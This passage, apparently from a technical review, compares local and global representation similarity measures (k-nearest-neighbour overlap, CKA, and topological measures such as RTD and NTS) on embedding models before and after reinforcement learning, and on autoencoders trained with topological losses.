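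In dense data, a single small change to every vector could produce both a high CKA and a moderate overlap, as in the earlier example with random errors, so the two results don't require separate processes. The data here are likely to be dense because many tokens come from the same few solutions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made a small change to all the vectors that only the local measure was sensitive enough to detect.

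The results after embedding training are better evidence that the two scales behave differently, because the measures moved in opposite directions. CKA between the pair rose, while overlap fell from 0.484 to 0.474 at k = 10 and from 0.577 to 0.531 at k = 50. Most of the realignment happened in the first 200 of about 780 training steps. The study calls the local change irreversible.

That word is too strong for such a small drop. Separate training makes two models differ even if they start from the same weights. Comparing two embedding models trained from the same starting model with different seeds would show how much overlap to expect without any reinforcement learning.

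The local change also had little practical effect. On a large multilingual benchmark, the embedding models made before and after reinforcement learning scored 46.19 and 46.25. Neighbour relations among mathematical tokens may not matter for a benchmark that compares whole texts.

The fine-tuned model in this study is a smaller relative of the DeepSeek model that NTS matched to its parent. Here overlap, a local measure, and CKA, a global one, both found a large change. NTS would add to these measures if it could recognise a model's origin when both fail, but the two studies don't yet show this because they used different model sizes, inputs and preprocessing.

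### Whether topology adds to a local and a global measure

In a rough check using the ReSi results for graph networks, RTD scored higher than overlap, RSA and CKA in 11 of the 59 combinations of test, network and dataset, or 19%. If all four measures were equally good and never tied, each would come first in about 25%. Seven of the 11 combinations where RTD came first were from the tests with random labels and augmentation. RTD therefore doesn't improve on the other measures in general, but it might for particular changes in training.

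A measure need not come first to add information, since even one with a modest score could improve a prediction based on two others. To test this, researchers could predict the disagreement between pairs of networks from overlap and CKA, add RTD or NTS, and check whether the prediction improves on held-out networks. They should include overlap at several neighbourhood sizes, because a topological measure might otherwise improve the prediction only by capturing a scale that overlap at k = 10 misses.

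The evidence is weakest for loops and voids, the features most distinctive of topology. NTS, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite don't measure them, so their results on trained networks depend only on how clusters merge. Full RTD includes loops, but its published scores don't separate the effect of loops from that of clusters. The rings test comes closest to isolating loops, and IMD matched RTD on that test without computing a barcode.

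Topological losses may be more useful for training. Wang and Hu trained autoencoders to compress images of clothing and household objects into 16 numbers, with and without a loss from the RTD family. For the clothing images, SRTD raised the correlation between original and compressed distances from 0.87 to 0.96, and the share of triplets in the right order from 0.85 to 0.91. SRTD-lite gave 0.94 and 0.90 in about a third of the training time. These losses helped preserve global structure, but Wang and Hu did not compare them with a simpler loss that preserves distances directly.
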